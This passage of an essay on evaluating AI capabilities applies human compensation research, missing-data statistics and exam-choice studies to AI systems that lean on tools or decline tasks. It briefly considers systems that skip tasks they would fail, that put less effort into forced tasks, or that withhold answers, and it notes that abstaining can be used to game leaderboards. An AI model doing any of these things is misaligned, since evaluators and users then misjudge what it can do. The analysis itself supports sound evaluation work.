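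This is avoidance rather than compensation, because the patients hardly did the difficult tasks at all. *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism* (Livingston, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes something similar, called accommodation, among adults with social difficulties. One example is living abroad, where other people attribute a person's social differences to being foreign. An AI system's surroundings can hide its weaknesses in a similar way when its users learn which tasks it fails and stop assigning them.

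Goldstein also described true compensation. A patient with damage to one side of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, might at first fall or veer off course when walking. Later the patient learns to tilt the body and walks much better, although the damage is still there. If a doctor straightens the patient's posture, the improvement vanishes at once, which shows how much it depended on the tilt.

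His other cases show that a correct result can mislead. When he asked patients to pick out red wool from a set of samples, they often laid the skeins in a row from light to dark. As Holdrege (1999) recounts in *Seeing Things Right-Side Up*, the row seemed to show that they understood degrees of brightness. But they couldn't sort by brightness when asked to, or put a skein back in its place after someone had removed it. They had only compared each skein with the one beside it. Another patient could copy two sticks that met in a point at the top, because they looked like a roof, but couldn't copy the same shape upside down.

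Goldstein used the term "fallacy of effect" for the mistake of judging only by success or failure. He argued from typical examples, so his work shows that a correct answer can mislead in these ways, but not how often.

### Adults with dyslexia

Dyslexia provides clearer evidence because researchers can measure the suspected weakness separately from reading. The main difficulty is processing the sounds of words. Some people with dyslexia still read at a typical level by adulthood. They might have overcome the difficulty, developed the ability late or found another way to read.

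The studies that Livingston and Happé review suggest that adults who compensate for dyslexia read in a different way from other people. Even those with no measurable reading or spelling problems do poorly on sensitive tests, such as naming pictures quickly. They also read more slowly than other people under a time limit or with loud background noise. Some report that they match unfamiliar words to familiar ones with similar spelling, use visual images or rely on the meaning of the surrounding text. Brain scans generally show less activity in areas that process word sounds and more activity elsewhere.

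The case is convincing because several kinds of evidence agree. Slow reading alone could come from lack of practice, and unusual brain activity could have many causes. But neither genuine recovery nor late development explains the lasting difficulty with word sounds.

### The 2018 study of autistic adolescents

The evidence on autism is weaker. Livingston, Colvert and colleagues studied 136 adolescents aged 10 to 15 who met criteria for autism or a milder form of it. They measured theory of mind by showing the adolescents four animations in which one triangle tries to influence what another thinks, and scoring their descriptions from 0 to 8. They measured social behaviour with a standard assessment in which a trained examiner interacts with each adolescent in a quiet setting.

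They then classed theory of mind as poor if a participant scored 4 or lower; 4 was the median score in a comparison group of 75 adolescents without autism. They classed social behaviour as good if a participant had no more social symptoms than the median for the autistic participants. Among those with poor theory of mind, they called the 42 with good social behaviour high compensators and the 40 with poor social behaviour low compensators.

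| Average score | Low compensators | High compensators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall IQ | 85.5 | 94.6 | 0.032 |
| Verbal IQ | 84.1 | 92.7 | 0.028 |
| Non-verbal IQ | 89.2 | 97.5 | 0.071 |
| Executive function (out of 100) | 74.8 | 83.5 | 0.022 |
| Anxiety, self-reported (out of 108) | 23.3 | 31.3 | 0.054 |
| Anxiety, reported by parents (out of 108) | 24.2 | 26.7 | 0.42 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups didn't really differ. Executive function covers planning, switching between rules and holding back automatic responses. The results fit the idea that people use general mental skills to work around a specific difficulty, and that doing so is stressful. But the anxiety result is borderline and comes from only 55 questionnaires, and parents' reports showed no clear difference.

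The way the researchers formed the groups limits what the study can show. A median split turns a continuous score into two labels, so adolescents one point apart can end up in opposite groups. It will also produce some "high compensators" even if nobody is compensating, because the two tests measure different things. Good social behaviour was only a little more common among participants with good theory of mind (34 of 54, or 63%) than among those with poor theory of mind (42 of 82, or 51%), and the difference could be due to chance. If the triangle test has little to do with how someone behaves in the assessment, a mismatch between the two scores is not evidence of compensation.

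Measurement error can also make people look like high compensators, because a test with four animations will give some capable people a low score on a bad day, and some of them will have good social skills. The high compensators scored slightly better on theory of mind, at 2.67 against 2.15. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but relative to the spread of scores it was nearly as large as the difference in overall IQ. Some high compensators may simply have had a milder difficulty. Livingston and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the two groups had similar non-social symptoms, but they accept that the groups may have been too small to reveal a real difference.

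Among participants with good theory of mind, they found no significant differences between those with good and poor social behaviour. They conclude that IQ and executive function matter particularly when theory of mind is poor. But only 54 participants had good theory of mind, and the study didn't test whether the differences were larger in one theory-of-mind group than in the other. Relative to the spread of scores, the difference in non-verbal IQ was slightly larger among those with good theory of mind.

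The study also cannot establish cause. Good executive function may help people compensate, or better social contact may help them develop executive function. Anxiety may result from compensating or be a reason to do it.

Adults' own accounts fill in some of what the scores leave out. In *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism* (Livingston, Shah and Happé, 2019), 136 adults with social difficulties, 58 of whom had an autism diagnosis, described how they managed socially. They found their strategies tiring, harder to use when distracted or stressed, and too slow for fast conversation. One man thought he could make all the right choices if he had "more time to reflect". The participants answered an advertisement, so their accounts can't show how common such experiences are. But the accounts fit the signs that Livingston and Happé had predicted.

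### Four probes for AI systems

The human research suggests four ways to look for compensation, and each has a counterpart for AI:

| Probe for people | Version for an AI system | Sign of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| A purer test of the suspected ability | Remove a tool or external memory | A sharp fall in the score |
| Time taken | Count the tokens the system uses | Far more tokens than on equally hard tasks |
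| A competing second task | Cap the length of reasoning, or make two tasks share one limit | A larger fall than on other tasks |
| An unfamiliar or ambiguous setting | Change the wording, layout or story | Failure on versions that need the same ability |

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a system answers questions about charts by searching the web for the original data. The most direct test is to remove the search tool. A second test is to keep the tool but use new charts with invented data, which the system can't find online. If the score falls in both cases, the system was probably relying on search.

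A fall in the score isn't enough by itself, because losing a tool or reasoning time can make a system worse at everything. The evaluator needs a comparison task that starts at a similar score but doesn't depend on the suspected ability:

extra drop = (drop on the suspect task) − (drop on the comparison task)

Imagine that a cap on reasoning lowers a system's chart score from 90% to 58% and its score on a comparison task from 88% to 80%. The chart score falls by 24 points more (32 − 8). If each of the four scores comes from 100 separate questions, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 9 to 39 points. The cap lowers the chart score more, but how much more is still very uncertain.

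Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so counting them is a rough substitute for timing a person. A system that needs 6,000 tokens to read a simple chart and 300 for an equally simple table may be using a roundabout method on the chart. The count doesn't identify that method, and it means little for a system that reasons at length about everything.

The competing task is the hardest probe to carry over from people to language models. It works in people because conscious strategies use general mental resources, such as attention, that the second task also needs. Language models may have no single equivalent of these resources. The closest counterpart is a limit on reasoning tokens, which both tasks then have to share. Without that limit, asking a model to do two things in one prompt may test only how well it follows complicated instructions.

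With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon did far worse on Kelly and colleagues' maths questions but only slightly worse on their vision questions. Its maths clearly depends on long reasoning, but that doesn't make its mathematical ability weak, just as people who use written working can still do maths. Dependence on reasoning is a sign of compensation only if the system should be able to do the task without it.

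An evaluator can easily change the names, numbers, order or layout of a task while keeping the required ability the same. This works in the same way as Goldstein's upside-down angle. Kelly and colleagues used it to catch models repeating the answer to a famous riddle after an important detail had changed. But their spatial puzzles showed that a failure on one version may come from a narrow weakness or from something in that version that the designers overlooked, so it is better to test several new versions than one.

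After one failure, Goldstein's patients could also fail at things they normally did well. When an AI system fails, its attempt stays in the conversation and may affect its later answers. Starting each test in a new session prevents one induced failure from looking like several weaknesses.

### Contortion and compensation

Two papers from October 2025 apply similar ideas directly to AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of general intelligence based on ten human abilities. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would match a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 and the newer GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored 0 for storing new long-term memories.

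People who used GPT-5 might not have noticed that zero. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that cover up a serious weakness. In one example, a developer puts an entire codebase or months of notes into a large context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the model then appears to remember them. This takes a lot of computation, and it fails when a job produces more material than fits. In the other, a model that recalls facts unreliably searches for them, which hides its poor recall and its inability to build up memories of its own experience.

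*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes a way to tell harmful dependence from useful support. Reynolds calls support "compensation" when it adds to an ability the system already has and "contortion" when it replaces a missing one. Contortion is therefore close to Livingston and Happé's shallow compensation.

The evaluator tests the system three times: with full support, with damaged support and with none. Damaging the support might mean corrupting 30% of the entries in a database or cutting the context window to 20% of its normal size. Reynolds gives these invented scores for two systems that retrieve information:

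| | Full support | Damaged support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Contortion | 80% | 45% | 20% |

In compensation, each step costs less than 20 percentage points. In contortion, the first step costs more than 30 points, or the second causes a near-total collapse. Reynolds also checks whether the system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. This check uses r, the correlation between the system's ability scores before and after the change:

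profile stability = (1 + r) / 2

A result above 0.7 counts as compensation and one below 0.5 as contortion.

Testing with damaged support is a good idea, because in real use support deteriorates more often than it disappears. The cut-offs need more work. A system that falls from 85% to 66% and then to 47% passes the test for gradual decline, because each drop is 19 points. A system that falls from 85% to 54% and stays there counts as contorted, although its final score is higher. A first drop of 25 points fits neither description.

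The stability measure can also miss the collapse it should detect. Reynolds gives an example profile of ten scores in which memory retrieval starts at 50. If removing a search tool cut that score to 20 and left the others unchanged, r would be 0.92 and profile stability 0.96, which is close to perfect. Stability stays high because retrieval was already one of the weakest abilities, so the profile keeps much the same shape. An evaluator should look at the affected ability directly.

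Evaluators also can't remove some kinds of support completely. A language model reads the question itself through its context window, so an evaluator can shorten the window or start a new session but can't switch the window off. A system trained to use search may do badly without it partly because it keeps trying to search. If so, telling it that the tool is unavailable could restore some of the score.

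Neither paper measures how far a real system's scores fall when it loses a tool or memory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue from known features of the systems, and Reynolds's figures are illustrative. Kelly and colleagues did measure drops under reduced reasoning, but reasoning is a different kind of support from a tool or memory. The case for testing AI systems by removing supports therefore rests more on the method's logic and on the evidence from humans than on a record of successful diagnoses.

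### Does the route matter?

One objection is that a system has a capability if it can do the task reliably, by whatever route. Employers rarely mind when people use calculators and notebooks. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability also requires reliable success, not a humanlike method, although it excludes success through memorisation or gaming the test. On this view, a system that scores 90% with support and 45% without has a 90% capability whenever the support is available, and Reynolds is wrong to say that it has demonstrated only 45%.

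The objection is right if the evaluator wants to predict performance on the same task under the same conditions. A company that will always run a system with its search tool should test it with that tool, because a score without it would be misleadingly low.

The route matters when the task or its conditions may change. Suppose the support works in a share w of the new cases:

expected success = w × (success with support) + (1 − w) × (success without support)

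Reynolds's two imaginary systems both score 80% with full support, but without it one scores 65% and the other 20%. If the support works in 95% of new cases, their expected success rates are about 79% and 77%, so the difference in their unsupported scores hardly matters. If it works in half of them, the rates are about 73% and 50%. An evaluator who had tested both systems only with full support would have no reason to expect this gap.

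"Support" can also mean a familiar format or a memorised rule. Goldstein's patient could lay out skeins of wool in order by comparing each one with its neighbour, but this method failed when he had to put one skein back. Predicting that failure required knowing how he had made the row.

Long tasks may provide an example of compensation in AI. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) examines how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer, with length measured by the time a person would need. GPT-4 succeeded half the time on 4-minute tasks, and Anthropic's Mythos does so on 16-hour tasks, which are 240 times as long. Yet the shape of the decline has barely changed. For GPT-4 and later models, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time is about 0.2 times the length at which they succeed half the time. For people, the figure is 0.04, so their success falls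 more gradually.

Mineault and colleagues infer that models have improved mainly by making fewer mistakes at each step, while people are better at noticing mistakes and recovering from them. If so, accuracy is making up for weak error correction. The difference matters little on tasks of the length already tested, but it would matter on longer ones. Suppose a model and a person both succeed half the time at 16 hours, and their success rates each follow a Weibull curve, a standard model for how long things last before they fail. At 64 hours, the person would succeed about 32% of the time and the model about 16%. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the calculation extends each curve well beyond the points that define it.

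A system that has a way to compensate may not use it. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build an app for practising chess endings in which one move wins. The models wrote sophisticated code for the board but often set up impossible positions. One app already included a chess library that could have checked the positions, but the model didn't use it. Livingston and Happé note that people may need insight into a difficulty before they can work around it, and this seems to apply to AI systems too. Before counting a tool as part of a system's capability, an evaluator should check that the system uses it without being reminded.

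It makes sense for a capability profile to record scores both with and without support, and to name the support. A single combined score would hide what a user needs to know when conditions change. The two scores can also help an evaluator choose a pooling rule, since they show how far a strength makes up for a particular weakness.

Deep compensation is the hardest case for anyone who insists that how a system succeeds matters. If a system reads charts in a way no person would, but does so quickly, without tools and on every new version the evaluator can devise, the label "weak at reading charts" predicts nothing unless someone finds a chart on which the method fails. Millière and Rathkopf would say that such a system can read charts, and for a capability profile they would be right.

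## Estimating performance on tasks the system did not attempt

When a system declines a task or works on a different one, it produces no answer to probe, unlike when it uses a substitute method, so the evaluator has to estimate what the result would have been. Exam boards face the same problem when students leave questions blank or choose which ones to answer. How large the error in an estimate can be depends mostly on why the results are missing.

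### Why results are missing

Suppose a printing fault removes a few random pages from a student's maths exam. Which pages are missing has nothing to do with her or the questions, so her score on the remaining pages is a fair estimate of what she would have scored on the whole exam. Statisticians call the missing results "missing completely at random".

Now suppose a computer runs the exam and picks a harder question after each right answer and an easier one after each wrong answer. Her ability affects which questions she never sees, but only through her recorded answers. Statisticians call the missing results "missing at random", even though the gaps follow a pattern. The term means that, given the recorded answers, the chance that a result is missing doesn't depend on what the result would have been.

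If the student reads every question and skips the ones she finds hard, the skipped answers are missing not at random. Two questions may look equally difficult to the examiner even though the student can answer only one of them, and her recorded answers don't show that the one she skipped was harder for her.

*A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* gives the definitions formally. Y stands for all the results, including the ones nobody saw, Y_obs for the results on record, and M for the list of which results are missing:

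- Missing completely at random: P(M given Y) = P(M)
- Missing at random: P(M given Y) = P(M given Y_obs)
- Missing not at random: M still depends on the unseen results, even after taking Y_obs into account

Results can be missing from an AI evaluation for several reasons: a server fault may wipe out a random batch of runs, an adaptive test may leave out easy questions, or the system may decline tasks it would fail. These gaps can look the same in a spreadsheet. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) examines when an examiner can safely ignore the cause of a gap, covering adaptive tests, time limits, omitted answers and choice of questions.

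### What the attempted tasks can and can't tell

Imagine a system that receives 1,000 tasks, attempts 700 of them and gets 630 right. An evaluator could report any of these figures:

| Treatment of the 300 skipped tasks | Calculation | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 630 / 700 | 90% |
| Count them as wrong | 630 / 1,000 | 63% |
| Assume nothing about them | from 630 / 1,000 to 930 / 1,000 | 63% to 93% |

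Unlike the range, each single figure depends on a guess about the 300 skipped tasks. Using 90% as the estimate for all 1,000 tasks means assuming that the system would have got 270 of the skipped tasks right, and using 63% means assuming that it would have got none of them right.

If a system attempts a share a of the tasks and succeeds on a share s of those, its success rate over all the tasks lies between these limits:

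lowest = a × s

highest = a × s + (1 − a)

The width of the range is 1 − a, the share of tasks the system skipped. A bigger test doesn't narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from the missing results and not from the size of the sample. If the system skipped 30% of 10,000 tasks, the range would still be 30 points wide.

An evaluator can narrow the range with assumptions that are easy to defend. If the system is unlikely to do better on the tasks it skips than on the ones it attempts, the upper bound falls to 90%. If every task is multiple choice with four options, blind guessing would get about a quarter of the skipped tasks right, which raises the lower bound to 70.5%.

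A stronger assumption is that the results are missing at random once the evaluator accounts for difficulty. Suppose 550 of the tasks are easy and 450 are hard. The system attempts 500 easy tasks and gets 96% right, and attempts 200 hard tasks and gets 75% right. If it would do equally well on the skipped tasks of each kind, it would get about 236 of those 300 right, for an overall rate of 87%. This estimate is better than one that treats the skipped tasks as if they were like the attempted ones. But if the system can tell which hard tasks it would fail and skips them, 87% is still too high, and the evaluator can't tell by how much from the 700 results.

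Skipped tasks create more uncertainty in a capability profile than in an overall score, because they tend to cluster in particular areas. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 tasks involve reading charts, and the system attempts only 50 of those and gets 45 right. Its accuracy on the charts it attempts is 90%, the same as on the other tasks it attempts. But without assumptions about the 200 it skipped, its success rate on all the chart tasks could be anything from 18% to 98%.

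### Forcing a random sample of skipped tasks

The cheapest way out is usually to make the system attempt some of what it skipped. The evaluator draws 100 of the 300 skipped tasks at random and runs them as forced trials. If the system gets 40 right, the estimate for all the skipped tasks is 40%, and the overall estimate is:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%

The sample of skipped tasks has to be random. If the evaluator picks tasks that look interesting, or lets the system pick which ones to try, the sample will have selection bias, just as the original results did.

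With m forced tasks and a success rate of p among them, the 95% margin of error on the overall figure is about:

1.96 × (1 − a) × √(p(1 − p) / m)

Here the margin is 2.9 points, so the overall rate is roughly 72% to 78%. The margin is small because the uncertain part covers only 30% of the tasks. Even 25 forced tasks with the same success rate would give a margin of about 6 points, which is a range of about 12 points instead of 30. The formula slightly overstates the margin if the evaluator cares only about these 1,000 tasks. If the tasks represent a much larger set of similar tasks, the 700 results also have sampling error, and the range widens to about 71% to 79%.

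The forced tasks can also show where the system is weak. Suppose 67 of the 100 are chart tasks, and the system gets 15 of those right and 25 of the other 33. Its estimated success rate, which was 90% for both groups before the forced tasks, is now 36% on charts and 88% on everything else.

GPT-5-mini answered 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly and skipped 63%. Without assumptions about the skipped questions, it could have scored anywhere from 16% to 79% if it had answered them all. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, it got about 22% right. Counting skipped questions as wrong had therefore underestimated its performance by about 6 points. Excluding them would have given 43%, about twice the rate it achieved when it had to guess.

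This estimate assumes that the system tries as hard on a forced task as it would if it had chosen that task. If the system could do 60% of the skipped tasks but gives up early on some and scores 40%, the true overall figure is 81% and the estimate of 75% is too low. The margin of error doesn't account for this, and forcing more tasks won't reveal it. The estimate can also be too high if the evaluator gives the system extra prompts or a larger reasoning budget that it didn't have on the other 700 tasks.

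Evaluators can partly check whether the forcing instruction itself lowers accuracy by applying it to a random sample of tasks the system attempted willingly. If accuracy on those tasks drops from 90% to 80%, the instruction is lowering it. If accuracy stays at 90%, that suggests the instruction is harmless, but the system may still be holding back only on the tasks it had declined.

Some systems will decline tasks even when told not to. If the system gets 40 of the 100 forced tasks right, gets 40 wrong and declines 20, the evaluator can apply the bounds again. Success on the skipped tasks is then between 40% and 60%, and overall success between 75% and 81%, before allowing for sampling error.

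### Exams with optional questions

Educational researchers have long argued about missing answers because many exams let students choose their questions. *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013) traces the practice back at least to an Oxford examination of 1858. It is usually defended as fair because if one history teacher spends a month on the Civil War and another spends it on civil rights, students from both classes should be able to show what they can do.

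Questions that test takers choose between may not be equally hard. Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998), in *Problem choice by test takers*, studied an Oregon state assessment in which students picked one of two problems, and found that scores differed with the choice. They concluded that offering a choice might be justified, but that high-stakes decisions would require some form of equating, which means adjusting scores for differences in difficulty.

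To equate two optional exam questions, an examiner needs to know how students would have done on the one they didn't choose. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, concluded that this takes extra data from an unselected sample of fully motivated examinees. With an AI system, drawing the forced tasks at random avoids selection, and the assumption about effort corresponds to full motivation.

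Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, identified two conditions that must hold for an examiner to rely on a standard statistical model without the extra data. Given the visible answers, a student's choice of questions must provide no further information about how she would have done on the questions she left out, or about her ability. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, explain that the first condition means students can't tell which questions they would get right, and the second means stronger and weaker students don't lean towards easier or harder questions. A student who chooses sensibly breaks at least the first condition.

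Bradlow and Thomas also simulated 5,000 students taking a test with 50 compulsory questions and 75 optional pairs. When students could tell which question of a pair they would get right, the standard model made the optional questions look much easier than they were and also underestimated the difficulty of the compulsory ones. The same error can occur when a benchmark estimates the difficulty of its questions from the results of AI models that skip questions. The simulation's other main scenario, in which weaker students picked the harder question 95% of the time, is less convincing. Patterson thinks it more likely that weaker students can't tell which question is harder.

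Several researchers tested the conditions on real students by asking them which questions they preferred and then having them answer all of them. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, did this with more than 200 high school students and multiple-choice chemistry questions. In one pair, question 12 was much harder than question 11, but about 20% of the students preferred it. Those students did far better on question 11, and the students who preferred question 11 did better than them on both. Choice was therefore related both to ability and to answers that a normal exam would never have collected. Thissen and colleagues concluded that a test with choice is fair only when the questions are interchangeable, which makes the choice unnecessary. If the questions aren't interchangeable, the examiner can't equate them without the missing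 answers.

Essays give a milder picture. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Choice Among Essay Topics*, had students of US and European history state which of two topics they preferred and then write on both:

| | US history | European history |
|---|---|---|
| Scored higher on the topic they had not preferred | 32% | 29% |
| Correlation of preferred essay with an outside measure of history proficiency | 0.40 | 0.52 |
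| Correlation of the other essay with the same measure | 0.34 | 0.44 |

On average, students scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the preferred topic. An examiner who saw only the chosen essays would therefore overestimate how well students write on an assigned topic. But the chosen essays correlated slightly more strongly with the outside measure, so they weren't a worse guide to general skill in history. Some of the apparent wrong choices must also be due to noise, since one essay with one set of marks is a rough measurement.

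None of these experiments fully settles whether people try as hard on questions they didn't want. Powers and Bennett (1998), in *Effects of Examinee Choice on a Test of Divergent Thinking*, gave students taking a graduate admissions test different versions of an experimental section. Students who had chosen a question did significantly better on it than students who had to answer it, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations according to Patterson. The difference probably came partly from choosing well and partly from trying harder.

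Culpepper and Balamuta (2015), in *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, proposed a design that leaves no answers missing. Each person answers two questions and chooses one of them, and a payout gives people a reason to choose well. An evaluator could copy this by having a system attempt every task and then mark the answers it wants to submit. The unsubmitted answers would show what it can do, and the submissions would show what it would have let a user see. I expect this to work better than ordering the system to attempt tasks it declined, though a system that plans to withhold an answer may also put less work into it.

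### Models of ability and omission

Forced trials aren't always possible. An outside researcher may have only a company's published results, or the model may no longer be available. The alternative is to model the skipping.

A standard item response model uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as ADeLe. The chance of a right answer depends on a person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, describes an extension that adds a second curve for whether the person answers at all:

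chance of attempting = 1 / (1 + e^−(willingness − threshold))

In the full version, questions can also differ in how sharply they separate strong people from weak ones. The model estimates ability and willingness together, along with the correlation between them. If people who skip many questions also tend to do badly on the ones they attempt, the model lowers its ability estimate for anyone who skips many.

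The model can correct for a general tendency to skip questions, but it assumes that, given someone's overall willingness to answer, whether they skip a particular question is unrelated to whether they would have answered it correctly. This assumption fails when people can recognise the questions they would get wrong, and the better they are at recognising them, the worse the model performs.

Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, measured the damage by simulating 3,000 people answering 32 questions. They deleted about 30% of the answers in different ways and checked how far each method's estimate of average ability was from the truth, in standard deviations of ability:

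| Treatment of blanks | Blanks unrelated to the answer | Wrong answers three times as likely to be blank | Only wrong answers blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | −0.74 | −0.38 | 0.00 |
| Ignore | 0.00 | +0.45 | +0.96 |
| Model ability and willingness | 0.00 | +0.44 | +0.93 |

The more sophisticated model is barely more accurate than ignoring the blanks, but it does well when its assumption holds. In another simulation, where blanks depended only on willingness, its error was close to zero, while counting blanks as wrong gave an error of −0.93. Every method fails in the middle column, which is the case most like the 1,000-task example. If the forced trials are right, the system in that example skipped 16% of the tasks it could do and 72% of the tasks it couldn't.

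The evaluator can't tell from the data which column applies. Pohl and Becker found that the model fitted about equally well whether the blanks came from a general habit or from the answers themselves. The model can still indicate that something is wrong. For 2,616 Italian students who took 22 maths questions in PISA 2012, an international school test, it showed that weaker students omitted more questions, but not why.

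A more flexible approach, the Mislevy-Wu model, lets the chance of skipping a question depend on whether the answer would have been right. Robitzsch applied it to maths results from PISA 2018 and found that this dependence was much stronger for questions with written answers than for multiple choice. For most countries, even counting blanks as wrong fitted better than the model of ability and willingness, which is evidence against assuming that a general habit of skipping explains the blanks. But Pohl and Becker point out that someone must specify how strongly correctness affects skipping, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know. Estimating it from the observed results depends on the assumed shape of the curves. They recommend using the model to see how much the conclusions change under different assumptions.

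Some direct evidence suggests that modelling how people choose questions can improve estimates of their performance. Liu and Wang, in *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items*, asked 513 students aged about 14 to choose between paired maths questions and then answer both. They hid the answers to the questions students hadn't chosen, fitted their models to the rest and compared the estimates with those from the complete data. Models that allowed for choice came closer to the complete-data estimates than standard models did. But this only shows improvement on seven pairs of questions, and some of these models don't scale. Pena and colleagues calculate that if students could choose any 20 questions out of 50, a model with separate parameters for every combination would need data from more than 900 trillion students.

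AI evaluators may have 15 or 20 models, many of them related, whereas Pohl and Becker had 3,000 simulated people. The methods also assume that a question hard for one system is hard for others, which is doubtful when systems have unusual strengths and weaknesses.

### Selection models and changing the penalty

Economists developed selection models for a similar gap. They see wages only for people who have jobs, and the people without jobs might have earned less. The best-known version, by James Heckman, uses one equation for whether a result appears and another for the result itself. A version for AI tasks could look like this:

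the system attempts a task if A − B × penalty + u > 0

the system would succeed at it if C + v > 0

A, B and C are numbers to estimate, and u and v stand for whatever else about a task affects whether the system attempts it and whether it succeeds. The model assumes that u and v are normally distributed with correlation r. If r is positive, the system tends to attempt the tasks it can do.

With 700 attempts and 630 right answers at a single penalty, the data fit every value of r equally well, and the choice of r settles the answer:

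| Assumed r | Estimated success on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| −1 | 93% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.76 | 75% |
| 1 | 63% |

The model has reproduced the original range of 63% to 93%. Narrowing this range requires a variable that changes whether the system attempts a task without changing whether it would succeed. The stated penalty for errors is a natural candidate, because an evaluator can set it at random.

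Suppose the evaluator lowers the penalty, and the system now attempts 850 tasks and gets 713 right. If it still attempts the original 700 with the same results, it got 83 of the extra 150 right. Its success rate on these borderline tasks is 55%, much lower than the 90% on the first 700. Even without a model, the possible range for its success rate on all 1,000 tasks shrinks to between 71% and 86%. The selection model extends the decline to the 150 tasks the system still skips, which gives an estimate of about 75%. If the system had gotten 741 right instead, the same model would have given about 83%.

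This method can fail in three ways. First, a system that expects to lose 9 points for an error may check its work more carefully, so the penalty would change its success rate as well as which tasks it attempts. The evaluator can look for this by comparing results on tasks the system attempts under both penalties. Second, the penalty may barely affect what the system attempts. Two of the model variants that Terven and colleagues trained hardly responded to a higher stated threshold, which would give a selection model almost no variation in attempts to estimate from. Third, the estimate for tasks the system never attempts at any penalty still depends on the assumed normal distributions, which nobody can check without results from those tasks. In that case, forcing the system to attempt a few dozen of them is better than refining the model.

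### How benchmarks score declined tasks

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose the system from the example, A, is compared with a system B that attempts all 1,000 tasks and gets 800 right. If the benchmark ignores skipped tasks, A wins by 90% to 80%. If it counts them as wrong, B wins by 80% to 63%. The assumption-free range for A includes 80%, so it doesn't show which system is better. The forced sample puts A at an estimated 72% to 78%, which is below B's score, so B ranks higher.

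*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K give no credit for abstaining, like most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, deliberately does the same. It counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect, so every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can raise its accuracy by abstaining on difficult ones. It also includes a separate forced-guess test that examines some of the refusals without changing the main scores.

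Robitzsch makes the same argument about countries. If PISA ignored blanks, a country could raise its average by teaching students to skip questions they would probably fail. Developers could exploit a leaderboard in the same way, which is a good reason to count skips as wrong there even when that underestimates ability. A capability profile can reasonably use a different figure, because its purpose is to give the best available estimate.

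Research on persuasion has no agreed rule for scoring refusals. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) adapted seven academic studies and found that five didn't mention refusals. It distinguishes between counting refusals as zero, which measures the model as deployed, and excluding them, which measures the model when it attempts the task. For someone worried about misuse, the score that excludes refusals may matter more, since a user may find a way around them.

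*AgentAbstain* (2026) shows how much a scoring rule can matter. It tests whether agents act when they should and hold back when they shouldn't. In 17.8% of the runs where holding back was right, the agent took no critical action but never said why. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because they give the user no information to act on. Giving them half credit barely changes the ranking of the 17 models, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Full credit lowers the correlation to 0.809 and raises Kimi K2.5's score by 24.1 percentage points.

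Missing results also affect evaluations in which a language model is the judge. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions. In a test of relevance, one judge declined a quarter of the items and another declined none. Rewording could also change whether a judge answered, so comparing only completed verdicts could mean comparing different sets of items. *JudgeSense* therefore reports worst-case bounds alongside its estimates, and the bounds are wide where refusals are common.

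Even the number of skipped tasks may be uncertain. A system can bury "I'm not sure" in a long answer or give half a solution, and the evaluator has to decide whether that counts as an attempt. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a language model to detect abstentions and scores them separately from accuracy. The detector's labels matched human labels 88% of the time. If a detector mislabeled 12% of the skipped tasks and 12% of the attempted tasks in the 1,000-task example, it would report about 348 skipped tasks instead of 300, and 84 of those would be tasks the system had attempted.

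## What a system's choice of tasks reveals

Skipped tasks leave gaps in the results, but which tasks a system skips is also evidence about its abilities. If an assistant repeatedly avoids charts, it may be because it reads them badly. That inference is sound only if the assistant can estimate its chance of success, acts on that estimate, and has no other strong reason to avoid charts.

An evaluator can measure how much a skip reveals by comparing how often the system skips tasks it would fail with how often it skips tasks it could do. In the 1,000-task example, those rates were 72% and 16%. The system is therefore 4.5 times as likely to skip a task it would fail as one it could do, and the chance of failure is 60% on a skipped task, compared with 25% on a randomly chosen one. If the system also skips half of its remaining tasks for reasons unrelated to skill, the two rates become 86% and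 58%, and the chance of failure on a skipped task falls to 33%. The system would still fail the same tasks, but an evaluator could learn very little from its choices about which ones they are.

### Animals that can decline a test

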